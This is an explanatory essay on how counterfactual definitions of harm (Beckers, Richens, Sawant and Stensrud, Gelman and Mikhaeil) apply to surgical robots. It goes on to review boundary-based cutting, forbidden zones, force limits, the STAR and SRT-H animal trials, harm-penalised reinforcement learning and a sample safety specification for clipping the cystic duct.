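When competent surgery is one of the alternatives, Beckers and colleagues' formula gives the same two figures for harm whether the default utility is 0.6 or 0.95. Raising the default to 1, for perfect health, leaves the harm at 0.15 because competent surgery was the best result available. But if the only alternative in the model were no operation, the formula would give zero harm even with a default of 1, because not operating would have been worse than what happened. Anyone who wanted to hide the harm from the nick could therefore leave competent surgery out of the model.

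The alternatives also matter in an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Shiffrin, where a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the model includes only pulling her out or leaving her, the rescue does not harm her. If it also includes a gentler pull, the rescue harms her when the default is survival with an intact arm, but not when the default is drowning. In surgery, engineers could decide in advance which alternatives to include by asking surgeons what a competent colleague could do with the same anatomy.

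The baseline can also determine who operates. Suppose a surgeon leaves every patient at 0.95, while a robot leaves 90 of every 100 patients at 0.97 and the other ten at 0.8. The robot's average is slightly better, at 0.953. With the surgeon as the baseline, its expected harm is 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.015. If λ is 1, the robot scores 0.938 and the surgeon is chosen with 0.95.

Now suppose the hospital has used the robot for years and treats it as the default. The surgeon would leave 90 of every 100 patients worse off by 0.02 than the robot would, for an expected harm of 0.018. She scores 0.932 against the robot's 0.953, so the hospital keeps using the robot. A harm penalty favours whatever is already the default, because harm is measured against the default and the default itself therefore has none. This is sensible while surgeons' results are much better known than robots', but it would be a poor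 reason to keep using either forever.

### Where the incision goes

In this example, a clean gallbladder removal scores 0.95, which already accounts for the sore abdomen and the scars. If the default is no operation, the formula gives a benefit of 0.35 and no harm. It therefore doesn't count the incision as harm, or any small injuries that the operation's benefit outweighs.

Beckers and colleagues combine everything that happens to a person into one outcome to avoid asking how one part of the outcome affects another. This is convenient for a rule against harm on balance, but less useful for finding harm in one respect or for a rule that requires a robot to justify each injury.

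Richens and colleagues offer a second formula, for path-specific harm, which counts only some of the ways an action affects a person. An incision affects the patient by wounding her and by giving the surgeon access to the gallbladder. To count only the wound, an investigator imagines that the gallbladder was removed without an incision. If the patient would then have been at 0.98, the incision's path-specific harm is 0.03.

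The same formula can handle the torn artery. The investigator counts only the tear's direct effects on the patient and ignores the causal path by which it prevented the aorta from bursting.

However, somebody has to choose which causal routes to count. Richens and colleagues accept that their formula does not determine this, and they give two stories with the same causal structure to show why. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They think the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not, so they count only the direct route in the first story and every route in the second.

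A surgical team could avoid some of the arbitrariness by calculating both figures for every operation. The total would show whether the patient was better off, and the path-specific figure would show how much the operation injured them in the process. A robot that achieved the same total with smaller wounds would have a measurably better result.

### What each side objects to

In Beckers and colleagues' best-known objection to using a default action, a doctor prescribes the usual drug and causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives zero harm.

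Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not have to be what the doctor should have done. Someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug, which gives the expected answer. This is a fair reply, but it makes the answer depend on how the question is worded. A manufacturer that chose its robot's standard program as the default would be comparing the program with itself, and so would always find that it had done no harm.

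Beckers and colleagues also object to using no treatment as the default, because a hospital that turned everyone away would then harm nobody. This is a serious problem for a system that only minimises harm, but less serious for Richens and colleagues' penalised score, which also counts the lives that treatment saves. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the system would prefer Treatment 2 as long as λ was below 3.

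Their own approach has a similar weakness. In one of their examples, a patient can take a drug that keeps her stable at 0.5 or have an operation that cures her but has a small chance of killing her. If the default is 1, minimising expected harm favours the operation. If the default is 0.5 because she is used to the drug, the drug causes no harm and the operation has a small expected harm, so the same rule favours the drug. Beckers and colleagues present this as a reasonable way to avoid gambling when the alternative is good enough, but the rule would favour the drug even if the operation killed only one patient in a million, a risk that someone with manageable gallstone pain might well accept.

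The two groups also calculate different amounts of harm for the treatments in the table. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of those. Beckers and colleagues consider every available alternative, so they find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and they count all of them as harmed, including those who would otherwise have died of the disease.

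Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 never makes anyone worse off than no treatment, so it is odd to call it harmful just because a different drug would have worked better for some people. Doctors usually call such a drug less effective. The larger figure makes more sense if the doctor could have found out in advance which drug would work. If a scan would have shown that a patient's duct was in an unusual place, it seems fair to compare the robot's cut with the cut it would have made using the scan.

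Another objection from Richens and colleagues is especially relevant to surgery. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount because she feels sorry for him. If the default is the money Bob started with, H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. By the same reasoning, a robot that cut a patient's bile duct would not have harmed her if a surgeon repaired it so well that she recovered exactly as expected. Path-specific harm can still count the cut, because the investigator can set the repair aside.

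Richens and colleagues also think that H2 counts too many things as harm. In one example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Halpern's definition allows an investigator to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire. The officer's decision then counts as harming the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him.

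The last dispute is about computation. Beckers and colleagues prove that the time needed to check their conditions can grow very quickly with the number of variables, but they expect real cases to involve only a few. Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses, too many to check one by one. A robot's blade can also move in infinitely many ways. The conditions are therefore better suited to an inquiry into one accident, where investigators can agree on a few alternatives, than to software that chooses cuts during surgery.

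### Adding up harm across patients

Richens and colleagues' formula gives an average, which doesn't show who is harmed. Two robots can have the same expected harm even if one injures patients more or less at random while the other mainly injures people with scars from earlier operations. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately. They then add a penalty if the average harm in any of those groups exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. Someone would still have to choose the groups, the amount and the penalty.

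They also consider weighting small probabilities, because people ignore some unlikely dangers and exaggerate others. Drivers, for instance, accept a tiny chance of a fatal crash on every trip but find an equally small chance of dying from a poisonous gas frightening. A hospital could use such weights to predict whether patients will accept a robot. Using them to decide whether the robot is safe enough would be harder to justify, since a death is just as bad when the danger is familiar.

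### What a trial cannot show

Both formulas depend on what would have happened to the same person under a different action, and nobody can observe that. A trial of gallbladder removal can show how many patients do well with a robot and how many do well with a surgeon, but not how many of those who did badly with the robot would have done well with the surgeon.

In the example of the two treatments, a trial of either one would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. Those figures fit both a treatment that harms nobody and one that kills 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived. The trials therefore could not show that treatment 1 is harmless and treatment 2 is not, which has to be learned from how the drugs work.

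Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, consider this a fundamental weakness. Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that patients who do well under one treatment tend to do well under the other, but no experiment can test that assumption. Detailed information about patients can help when there are only two possible outcomes, such as survival and death, but Sawant and Stensrud expect it to help much less when there are many.

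The range is much narrower for rare injuries. If the robotic and keyhole patients in the American records were comparable, their bile duct injury rates of 0.7% and 0.2% would mean that between 0.5% and 0.7% of patients would have a duct injury with the robot but not without it. For the injury that matters most here, the difficulty of comparing the groups fairly is a bigger obstacle than the impossibility of observing both outcomes in the same patient.

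### Three tuberculosis treatments that go round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud also describe a hypothetical case in which avoiding harm leads to inconsistent choices. Patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill, can have strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. The six possible outcomes are ranked from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6).

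| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant infection (rank 2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop infection resistant to weaker drugs (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between a half and two-thirds of patients better off and the rest worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who never wants to harm more patients than she helps could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and later from strong to weak. But after both switches, between two-thirds and five-sixths of her patients would be worse off than if she had never treated them.

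This happens partly because the comparison counts how many patients are worse off but not by how much, so avoiding mild side effects counts as much as avoiding death. Richens and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of the difference. If it also uses the same default throughout, each treatment gets a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular.

In practice, however, the default changes with the standard of care. The example of the surgeon and the robot shows that changing the default can reverse a ranking even when the formula weighs the size of each harm. Regulators who compare each new surgical robot only with the previous model could therefore approve a series of robots, each acceptable compared with the last, and end up with one worse than an ordinary surgeon. Also comparing every model with competent surgery would prevent this.

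### The Russian roulette objection

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil published a different objection in 2025, based on Russian roulette. Suppose someone must play once with a single bullet and can swap a six-chamber gun for a seven-chamber one. Switching lowers the chance of dying from 1/6 to 1/7, so anyone would switch.

If the six-chamber gun is the default and the two guns' results are independent, the probability that the player would have died with the six-chamber gun but survives with the seven-chamber gun is 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42. The probability that the player would have survived with the six-chamber gun but dies with the seven-chamber gun is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. Switching to the safer gun therefore saves slightly more people than it kills. But if killing someone counts more than 1.2 times as much as saving someone, the formula favours the more dangerous gun.

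This is a strong argument against a large harm penalty when chance determines the outcome. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating what would have happened to each person as a probability rather than a settled fact. Everyone who switches guns then goes from a 1/6 to a 1/7 chance of death, so the switch harms nobody.

A defender of counterfactual harm could reply that medicine is often unlike roulette. A patient's allergy to a drug exists before she takes it, and the position of her bile duct is fixed before surgery. If a robot reliably cuts ducts that run in an unusual place and surgeons reliably spare them, there are particular patients whom the robot would harm. It makes sense to give them extra protection, ideally by identifying them and sending them to a surgeon. If the robot's arm instead jerks at random once in ten thousand operations, there are no such patients, and it makes more sense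 to compare the overall risks.

### Comparing averages instead

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition called interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if patients' average utility is lower with it than with the current standard of care. A good randomised trial can estimate both averages, so nobody has to guess what would have happened to each individual. Once the utilities are fixed, the rankings are always consistent, and they correctly place the safer gun higher.

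The result then depends mostly on the utilities. In the tuberculosis example, using the ranks as utilities gives all three treatments an average of 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud show that strong antibiotics become the best choice and no treatment the worst if both kinds of cure are rated far above any kind of infection. Rating latent infection almost as highly as a cure reverses this order of treatments. Both scales rank the six outcomes in the same order, so people who agree about which outcomes are better can still disagree about which treatment is harmful.

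Averages also cannot distinguish the two treatments Richens and colleagues began with, since 80% of patients survive with either. A patient who does not know whether she is allergic has a 20% chance of dying with either treatment, and it is not obvious why she should care whether the disease or the drug would kill her. Her doctor might care, because people usually feel more responsible for deaths they cause than for deaths they fail to prevent. Beckers and colleagues see a similar disagreement in a recent debate about personalised medicine. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn would treat a patient whenever the average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who work on causal models, would give extra weight to the probability of harming her. If harm and benefit count equally and the only outcomes are recovery and death, the two rules lead to the same decisions.

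Under the interventionist definition, the robot that averaged 0.953 does no harm, even though it leaves ten in 100 patients much worse off than a surgeon would have. A hospital that found this unacceptable could give a cut bile duct a lower utility, so that each cut lowered the robot's average more. It would need to know only how often the robot cuts the duct and how those patients fare afterwards, and it can record both.

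## How can a definition of injury be built into a robot?

A definition of injury built into a robot has to work before the robot cuts, whereas a hospital can count cut bile ducts after the operations. No sensor detects injury directly. A robot can measure where its instruments are, how hard they press and what the camera shows, so engineers have to define injury as something software can calculate from those measurements.

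### Cutting inside a planned shape

Robots that cut bone use the simplest method, which is to classify injury by where the robot cuts. ROBODOC, which surgeons first used on a patient in 1992, mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip. The surgeon places a model of the implant on a CT scan of the patient's leg, and the software converts the implant's outline into a volume. Removing bone counts as intended injury inside that volume and unintended injury outside it. TSolution One, ROBODOC's successor, works on the same principle.

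With Mako, a robot for hip and knee replacement, the surgeon moves the saw or burr herself. The robotic arm lets the tool move freely inside the planned volume and pushes back when it reaches the edge. Trackers on the patient's bones let the boundary move with the leg. Surgeons using ROBODOC clamp the bone instead, and the robot stops if the bone shifts.

AquaBeam, the waterjet for prostate surgery, applies the idea to a soft organ. The surgeon draws a contour on an ultrasound image, leaving out the muscle that controls urination, and the machine removes the tissue inside the contour. The review *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* cites this as an example of a robot completing an operation autonomously once people have supplied the images and the plan.

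These boundaries control only where the cutting tool removes tissue. In a ROBODOC trial that Honl and colleagues published in 2003, 11 of 61 robotic hips later dislocated, compared with 3 of 80 prepared by hand. When surgeons reoperated on dislocated hips, they found a torn tendon in one of the muscles that steady the joint. The planned volume covered only bone, so a robot could stay inside it while the patient lost the use of a muscle. AquaBeam's jet cuts blood vessels without sealing them, so a patient can bleed heavily even if every cut is inside the contour.

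### Matching the plan to the patient

Before the robot can follow a plan, its software has to locate the scanned bone on the operating table. Engineers call this step registration. The surgeon touches a probe to several points on the bone, and the software finds the rotation R and the shift t that best line up the scan with those points. A point p in the plan is at Rp + t in the robot's coordinates.

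The effect of a small rotation error in registration grows with distance from the centre of the rotation. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a point 100 mm away will be off by about 1.7 mm. The software reports how closely the touched points match the scan, but this can be misleading. If the surgeon touched points at only one end of the bone, the match could be excellent there and poor at the other end.

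A robot's log will show that every cut was inside the boundary even if a registration error put the boundary in the wrong place or a planning error gave it the wrong shape. The surgeon can catch a registration error by touching a landmark with the probe and checking that the screen shows the probe on it. The landmark would still match if the plan were wrong, so catching a planning error requires somebody to look at the scan again, preferably somebody who did not draw the plan.

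Registration can itself cause injury. For early ROBODOC operations, surgeons put metal pins into the thigh bone before the scan to give the robot fixed points to find, and some patients had knee pain from the pins.

The gallbladder shifts as instruments pull on it, so a robot cannot rely on a single registration there and has to keep working out positions from the camera image.

### Forbidden zones

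In soft tissue, it is often easier to specify where an instrument must not go. Software can calculate the distance d between the instrument and the nearest protected surface, such as the wall of the common bile duct. It can then create a forbidden zone around that surface by blocking any movement that would make d smaller than a safety margin m.

Engineers can also restrict movement to guide the surgeon along a path. The review *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes such a system for repairing an abnormal connection between a newborn's windpipe and gullet. The system limited how the instruments could move while surgeons looped the thread for a stitch. The surgeons finished sooner and found the work less tiring, but these results do not show whether the restrictions reduced injury.

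The margin has to allow for every source of error. Suppose the software can locate the duct to within 2 mm, the instrument tip can be 1 mm from where the robot calculates it is, and the tissue can move 1 mm between camera images. In the worst case these errors add up, so m should be at least 4 mm. Engineers also need to test the robot on the movements that surgery requires. The humanoid robot that surgeons steered during gallbladder removals in pigs strayed by an average of 1.30 mm when following a straight line but 10.40 mm when following a circle, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First*. A margin based on the straight-line test would be far too small for curved movements.

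A forbidden zone can also fail when the instrument never enters it. If the robot pulls too hard on the gallbladder, it can drag the common bile duct into the place where the clip is about to close. The software has to move the zone with the duct, which is difficult if fat or blood hides the duct from the camera. The margin also has to be larger for a cautery tool than for cold scissors, because heat spreads through tissue.

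### Force limits

A force limit stops the robot from pushing or pulling harder than a set amount. It can prevent some tears, particularly when an instrument catches on something the camera does not show. It does little to prevent cuts, because sharp scissors can cut through a duct with hardly any force.

The same force can do different amounts of damage depending on the contact area and the condition of the tissue. If a grasper presses with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple, over 10 square millimetres, the pressure is 0.2 newtons per square millimetre. If only a 1-square-millimetre corner of the jaw touches the tissue, the same force produces ten times the pressure. Inflamed tissue also tears more easily than healthy tissue, so a force limit based on tests of healthy organs may be too high for the patients who most need surgery.

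Duration matters as well. A grip that is harmless for ten seconds may damage tissue if held for ten minutes, because it cuts off the blood supply. A sensible rule would therefore limit both the force and how long the robot may apply it.

### STAR and the extra needle holes

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two ends of bowel together. Its 2022 trial is one of the few in which researchers tried to measure the tissue damage that an autonomous robot caused. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its tests on artificial bowel and in live pigs.

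STAR finds the edges of the bowel using markers that glow in near-infrared light. Software detects the pause between breaths, when the bowel is still, and proposes two stitching plans. The operator chooses one. After each stitch, STAR examines the bowel again, and if the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to approve a new plan. The operator also corrects the tool's position when a stitch misses.

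Every stitch makes planned holes in the bowel, so the number of holes is a poor measure of unintended injury. Saeidi and colleagues instead counted "suture hesitancy", which they defined for surgeons as putting the needle into the tissue and immediately pulling it out, and for STAR as a correction to the needle's position. The artificial bowel moved as if the patient were breathing, and the researchers also shifted it at random.

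| Test on artificial bowel | STAR | Surgeon, hand-held keyhole instruments | Surgeon, da Vinci robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bowels joined | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Hesitancy events per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in the spacing of stitches | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR made fewer needle errors and spaced its stitches more evenly, which matters because a wide gap between stitches can leak. But it was much slower than a surgeon using da Vinci.

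Operating on live animals was harder than stitching the artificial bowel. Saeidi and colleagues used STAR on four pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth with hand-held instruments for comparison. To protect the animals, the researchers required the operator to approve each firing of the needle, so STAR had less autonomy than in the artificial bowel. Of STAR's 86 stitches, 29 needed a manual adjustment. The surgeon repositioned the needle 9 times in 21 stitches. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took about 26.

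All the pigs survived the planned week. The researchers then filled each join with fluid until it leaked or the pressure reached 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached that pressure, while STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making joins that do not leak, but this is a generous reading of two low results out of four and a single comparison animal. Under the microscope, the joins showed no clear difference in wound healing, bruising or inflammation.

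The assessment therefore included tissue damage, but mostly needle errors near the join. The hesitancy measure does not cover a bruise from the grasper or a stitch that goes in smoothly at the wrong depth. It also counts every correction equally, although an extra hole at the edge of the bowel is less serious than one through a blood vessel.

### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

In July 2025 a team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical published the best-known experiment on autonomous gallbladder surgery, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They report that their robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. The organs were outside the body, and none had been in the robot's training data.

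SRT-H uses two models to control a da Vinci robot. The first turns camera images into an instruction in words, such as the next task or a correction like "move the right gripper away from me". The second turns that instruction into movements. Both were trained to imitate people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants without clinical qualifications, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations.

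The 17 tasks begin with grasping the neck of the gallbladder. The robot then places three clips on one tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after each of these four actions. It repeats this sequence on the other tube. The models use the labels "left tube", typically the cystic duct, and "right tube", typically the cystic artery. The procedure works only if someone has already confirmed that the left tube is the cystic duct and not the common bile duct.

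For the training data, people cleared the tissue around the duct and artery by hand until they had the critical view of safety. They also left out about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was unusual, such as an artery crossing the duct. Surgeons cannot exclude patients with unusual anatomy, and a robot is most likely to mistake one tube for another in these patients.

The headline of ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* overstates the result. According to the article, the robot completed one phase of the operation. It did not free the gallbladder from the liver. Whether the robot had zero help depends on what counts as help. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins, and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* refers to "only routine help from humans", and the training set-up included pauses for someone to load a new clip or change an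 instrument.

The *SRT-H* project page gives the success rate, the time taken and the number of corrections, but none of these measures tissue damage. A robot could place all six clips and make both cuts, yet still bruise the liver or stretch the common bile duct. A torn artery in a dead organ does not bleed, and researchers cannot wait a week to see whether a duct leaks. The researchers used red dye to check that the robot could cope with the appearance of blood, but the dye did not reproduce continuous bleeding.

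The corrections are more informative than the perfect score. In one video on the project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the language model redirects it to one. This ability to recover is a strength, because a robot that completed each of 17 tasks correctly 99% of the time and could not recover from mistakes would complete all of them only 84% of the time. But the robot can recover only until the clip closes or the scissors cut, so a near miss with an open clip applier should count as a warning even if the operation later succeeds.

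Eight successes also cannot rule out frequent failures. A robot with a true failure rate of 31% would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. Researchers would need about 1,500 operations without a bile duct injury to show with the same confidence that a robot causes such injuries in fewer than 0.2% of operations, the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery in the American records.

More recent trials in living animals have mostly automated less or left a surgeon in control. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that moved the camera on its own while surgeons removed kidneys from pigs. The robot did not cut anything, though a camera error could hide a bleeding vessel. In the humanoid trial, surgeons controlled the robots remotely, and UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* reports that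 the robots needed recalibrating several times during surgery. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, still describes STAR as the most advanced example of autonomous assistance before human trials. A robot has also reportedly carried out a gallbladder removal by itself in a live pig. For a trial like that, blood loss and the state of the bile duct a month later would be more informative than whether the robot finished the operation.

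### Teaching a robot with penalties

A robot that learns by imitation gets no separate signal for injury. It learns to avoid the common bile duct only because its teachers avoided it. Reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns which ones earn a high score, allows engineers to include injury explicitly. They can subtract a penalty from the score whenever the robot breaks a limit:

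score = reward − w × violation

Suppose the robot earns one point for each minute it saves and loses w points for each millimetre an instrument enters a forbidden zone. If the weight w is 0.5, the robot gains half a point by going 1 mm into the zone to save a minute, but if w is 10, it loses nine points. Training software can also raise w automatically until violations become rare enough.

This causes trouble when some violation is unavoidable from the start, for example when an instrument is already pressing on the duct as the robot takes over. The software then keeps raising w without ever reaching its target, and training can become unstable. It also makes little sense to penalise a robot for damage it could not have prevented.

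Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, propose penalising only the damage that the robot adds. They build on Richens and colleagues' formula for harm and compare the robot with a default policy, a fixed way of behaving that is meant to be safe. In simplified form, their measure is:

harm = max{0, g − max{0, g₀}}

Here g is how far the robot goes past the limit, negative if it stays clear, and g₀ is how far the default policy would have gone past it in the same circumstances. If the robot enters the forbidden zone by 3 mm and the default would have entered it by 2 mm, the harm is 1 mm. If the default would have stayed 5 mm clear, the harm is 3 mm. The inner maximum means the robot does not have to stay as far clear as the default would have.

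Vaskov and colleagues tested the idea in two driving simulations. In one, a rover had to get around a U-shaped track with unpredictable grip, and in the other, a lorry had to park its trailer. The default was to brake as hard as possible while steering towards the middle of the track or holding the wheel steady. They compared ten training methods, including two based on their own harm measure. One version counted how often the vehicle did worse than the default, and the other also measured how much worse it did.

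The counting version did best with the rover, causing harm in 2% of runs, compared with 3–10% for the other methods. For parking, the version that included severity did best, at 11%, compared with 14–23% for the others. These results are encouraging, but in each test, the other version did no better than some ordinary methods. A rate of 11% would also be far too high for surgery.

Because the researchers controlled the simulation, they could replay a run with exactly the same road grip and a different driver. Surgeons can't rerun a gallbladder removal, so engineers would need a simulator that could predict how the patient's tissue would have stretched or bled if the robot had pulled more gently.

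### Penalising harm when nobody can replay the case

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) present a method that learns from records of past cases. They define the harm rate as the probability that a patient does worse with the chosen action than with a reference action, usually a milder one. They then subtract β times this rate from the outcome, where β sets the weight given to harm.

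In their introductory example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but at each stage it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 points and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4. At the second stage, surgery averages 3 points per patient and medication 2.75, so the system switches to medication if β is greater than 0.5.

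Real records do not contain both outcomes for the same patient. Li and colleagues therefore assume a mathematical link between them. In the simplest version, the harm rate is:

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / σ), where σ = √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′)

Here r and r′ are the average outcomes with the chosen and reference actions, and s and s′ are the standard deviations, which measure how much outcomes vary from patient to patient. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The data can supply every number except ρ, the correlation between how well a patient does with one action and how well she would have done with the other.

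The choice of ρ can greatly change the estimated share of patients harmed. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. If ρ is 0, surgery harms 36% of patients. If ρ is 0.9, meaning that patients who do well with one treatment nearly always do well with the other, it harms 13%. The records would look the same in both cases. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values, which reflects this uncertainty but may leave a hospital with two different recommendations.

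They report that their method reduced harm in simulations and on data from HIV patients while keeping outcomes relatively good. The harm rate doesn't reflect how badly each patient is harmed, so they also provide a version that measures the size of the loss, which a surgical robot would need.

As in Richens and colleagues' formula, the reference action never counts as harm. If the reference is always the milder treatment, a robot trained with a large β could therefore learn to avoid difficult patients.

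### Proving that a robot will not cause harm

Training a robot with a penalty for harm makes harm less likely but does not rule it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical systems need guarantees like those engineers give for bridges and aircraft. It argues that testing alone cannot provide them, because testers may miss a failure and conditions may change after the tests.

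The proposal has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts what the system's actions will do. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally by proving it, or otherwise by putting an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In gallbladder surgery, the specification might be that no clip ever closes on the common bile duct, and the world model would include how tissue stretches and how often the camera software mislabels it.

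Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of wanting a system never to take an action that could plausibly cause harm to a human. This requires formal definitions of both harm and causation, and they admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. They cite the definition by Beckers and colleagues as a proposal, and add that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular context.

For surgery, the narrower option looks more promising. A general definition would require the verifier to know how well off the patient would have been under every alternative. To check a rule such as "No clip closes on the common bile duct", the verifier needs to know only where the clip is and what tissue it is closing on. This rule leaves out many harms, but engineers can add more rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that using several specifications may be wise.

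The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model assumes that software labels ducts correctly, the verifier can prove that a robot will never clip the common bile duct, but the robot could still clip it in a patient whose severe inflammation leads the software to mislabel it. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution where possible. A cautious model would treat any tube that might be the common bile duct as if it were. This is safer, but in some patients the robot would be unable to place any clips and would have to hand over to a surgeon.

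They also say that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set through collective deliberation. At present, a surgical robot's manufacturer largely sets this level under device standards.

### A sample specification for clipping the cystic duct

The following specification covers one step, closing and dividing the cystic duct, for a robot supervised by a surgeon. The numbers are examples, and a real team would have to justify each one with tests.

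| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permitted tissue | The robot may clip and cut only the cystic duct, at least 5 mm from where it joins the common bile duct. It places two clips on the side that stays in the patient and one on the gallbladder side, and cuts between them. |
| Protected tissue | The common bile duct, the arteries to the liver, and the bowel. |
| Preconditions | The surgeon has confirmed the critical view of safety on a saved image. The software labels the duct the same way from two camera angles. Consent covers the use of the robot. A surgeon is at the controls, and suction and a spare clip applier are ready. |
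| Movement limits | Instruments stay at least 4 mm from protected tissue. Both tips of the clip applier are visible beyond the duct before it closes. |
| Force limits | The robot pulls on the gallbladder with no more than 3 newtons, and for no more than two minutes at a time. |
| Stop conditions | The tissue has moved more than 3 mm since the last plan, a third tube appears, the label changes, the camera image freezes for half a second, or two attempts at a clip have failed. |
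| Action on stopping | If the clip is open, the robot backs away along the path it came by. If the clip has closed, the robot leaves it in place. If there is bleeding, the robot presses on the source and keeps the camera on it. |
| Handover | The surgeon can take control within ten seconds. The robot keeps holding the tissue until she confirms that she has it. |
| Record | The robot saves the image, the label and its confidence each time a clip or blade closes. Staff count any clip on the wrong structure as an unintended injury, even if someone removes it immediately. |

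Some of these requirements come from the experiments. STAR's software prompted for a new plan after 3 mm of movement. In the demonstrations for SRT-H, the operators avoided damaging the gallbladder by relaxing their pull on it while they fetched another clip. This suggests a limit on how long the tissue is pulled, as well as how hard.

The 4 mm margin may be too small. When STAR's operator corrected a stitch in a live pig, the average adjustment was 3.85 mm and the largest was just over 8 mm. STAR was doing a different job, but an 8 mm error beside the common bile duct could be disastrous. However, a cystic duct is often only 2–4 cm long and can be much shorter in an inflamed patient. If the duct is very short, doubling the margin would leave the robot no permitted place for its clips, so more patients would need a surgeon for this step.

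The two checks on identity are probably the most important part. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two safeguards that fail independently are much stronger than one. If the surgeon and the software each mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct in one of every 500 patients, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one of every 250,000. But the same scar tissue could mislead both, and then both might be wrong in close to one of every 500. A second camera angle helps only a little, since it shows the same scar. An X-ray with dye in the ducts is better evidence because it does not depend on how the surface looks.

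### Stopping while the patient bleeds

Braking was a reasonable default in the driving simulations because it usually makes a car less dangerous, but a surgical robot that stops partway through an operation leaves the patient with any wound that is open at that moment.

Suppose the robot tears an artery, which then bleeds at 200 ml a minute. If a surgeon at the controls stops the bleeding in 10 seconds, the patient loses about 33 ml. After four minutes of bleeding, the patient would have lost 800 ml, roughly a sixth of an adult's blood. Blood can also block the camera's view long before the loss becomes dangerous, so a surgeon who arrives late has a harder repair to do.

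A four-minute delay is realistic if somebody has to change equipment. In *Primarily Gasless Robot-Assisted Cholecystectomy in Dogs*, a study on dead animals, the robot had no clip applier. Each time the team swapped one of the robot's instruments for a hand-held applier, work stopped for about two to four minutes. The pauses caused no injury in that study, but a bleeding patient could not wait that long.

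The choice of default policy affects what a robot learns about such emergencies. If the default in Vaskov and colleagues' formula were "stop moving", the formula would count no extra harm from a robot that did nothing while the artery bled, or from one that pressed on it so clumsily that the bleeding barely slowed. If the default were "press on the artery and call the surgeon", the formula would penalise both. The robot that tore the artery should also be compared with one that did not tear it, because otherwise the penalty would cover only its response to the emergency.

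A robot that freezes can also injure a patient who is not bleeding. The ventilator moves the liver and the attached gallbladder, so a grasper that locks in position while holding the gallbladder will pull on it with every breath. Letting go may be worse if the grasper is pressing on a vessel. The right way to stop depends on what each instrument is doing, so engineers have to specify it for each step of the operation.

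Frequent stops also create risks. STAR needed a manual adjustment for about one stitch in three in live pigs, and supervision took up 10 of its 62 minutes. Stops keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer, and a surgeon who answers dozens of unnecessary alarms may start approving them without looking.

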